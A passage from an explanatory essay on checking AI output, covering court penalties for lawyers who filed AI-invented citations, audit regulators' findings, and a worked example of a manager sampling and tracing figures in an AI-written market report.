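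Lawyers can also be liable for filings that other lawyers wrote. In *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K*, Keckley (2026) reports that a judge penalised a local lawyer for failing to catch a colleague's fake citations. A Delaware judge, however, found three lawyers in breach of the rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

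Vaquill counted 158 American decisions involving lawyers that imposed a fine or awarded fees, and the median amount was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case that the judge called a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal. Some lawyers have lost the right to practise. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended the lawyer who had sent the 1,395 pages, though Court News Ohio reports that she had also neglected other clients.

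These penalties have not stopped lawyers from submitting invented cases. American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers keep doing it despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. Nobody can tell how many more decisions there would have been without penalties unless they know how much AI use grew.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalties make checking worthwhile. If looking up a case costs $5 of a lawyer's time, 1% of the AI's citations are invented and the court notices half of those, then with a $3,000 penalty each lookup saves an average of $15 in penalties. Lawyers who skip the lookup probably think that the chance of an invented case is close to zero. The lawyer in the case described by NWSidebar admitted to "blind trust" in AI programs. Telling such lawyers how often the tools are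 wrong might lead to more checking than raising the penalties would.

An accounting professor told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new employee had prepared it. This is good advice on how much authority to give AI, but it gives reviewers little help in finding errors. A new employee who struggles with a task usually shows it by asking questions or handing in untidy work, while AI output can be just as polished where it is wrong as where it is right.

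In 2024, audit firms told staff at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, that people who use generative AI remain responsible for the results. But in 2025 the FRC, its British counterpart, found that the six largest British firms weren't formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality, so partners at these firms sign audits without knowing how often the tools mislead their staff.

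The company that built the AI can also take responsibility for its output. After an earlier release of mathematical results in August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). In October, OpenAI withdrew the three faulty manuscripts within a day. Users of ordinary chatbots are unlikely to get a similar response, because the developer doesn't see most errors and rarely bears the consequences.

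| Practice | What it presumes | Whether AI output meets this |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by stakes | The user knows what depends on each output | Yes, though in prose it may be hard to see which claims matter |
| Recalculating or running | The output follows from its inputs by fixed rules | Yes for arithmetic, code and formal proofs, but not for most prose |
| Tracing to the source | The source exists and the claim came from it | Often not, but a failed trace exposes the error |
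| Random sampling | A defined set of outputs and a stable source | Yes for a finished batch; future answers need repeated samples |
| Independent second source | The second source would not fail for the same reason | Usually for original documents, less often for other AI models, never for the AI's own defence |
| Signed responsibility | The signer can check the work and will suffer if it is wrong | Only if a person or company signs and has time to check |

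### Two hours to check a market report

A manager is deciding whether her company should sell electric cargo bikes in Germany. An AI has written a 20-page market report with 60 figures and links to its sources, and she has two hours to check it. She spends the first ten minutes marking every figure and sorting them into four groups.

| Figures | Number | What she does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
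| Those the decision depends on, such as annual sales and the average price | 5 | Traces each one to its original source | 40 |
| Totals, shares and growth rates | 15 | Recalculates them in a spreadsheet | 15 |
| Other market figures, such as rivals' prices | 30 | Traces ten, chosen at random | 40 |
| Background, such as the years when rivals were founded | 10 | Leaves them unchecked | 0 |

With the ten minutes of sorting, this leaves 15 minutes for following up any errors.

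The report puts the German market at €900 million a year, from sales of 180,000 bikes at an average of €5,000. The multiplication is correct in the spreadsheet. But when the manager opens the source for the 180,000, she finds that the figure is for the whole European Union and that German sales were 60,000. The market is worth €300 million, a third of the report's figure. She uses some of the spare time to correct the other figures that depended on the 180,000, and to check the report's other uses of that source for the same mistake.

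Suppose the ten randomly chosen figures all turn out to be right. Most of the 20 unchecked figures in that group are then probably right too. But ten random checks would have missed every error about 4% of the time if seven of the 30 figures were wrong, and about 7% of the time if six were. The manager can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than six of the 20 unchecked figures are wrong.

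That is a worst case, and her best estimate can be much lower. If she had found one error in 20 similar checks of the AI's earlier reports, she could combine those with today's ten checks and estimate an error rate of one in 30, which implies less than one wrong figure among the 20 she hasn't checked. But if one of today's ten had been wrong, the worst case would have risen from six to nine. She would then have done better to look for the cause of the error than to rely on the sample.

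She can't infer anything from the sample about the ten background figures, because she left them out of it. These checks also can't reveal something important that the report omits, such as a subsidy that is about to end. To find that, she would have to start from another source, such as a German bicycle dealer or the trade press.

Before she passes the report on, the manager can mark each figure as traced, recalculated or unchecked. Her colleagues will then have the warnings the AI didn't give, and will know to check a rival's founding year before putting it in a press release.
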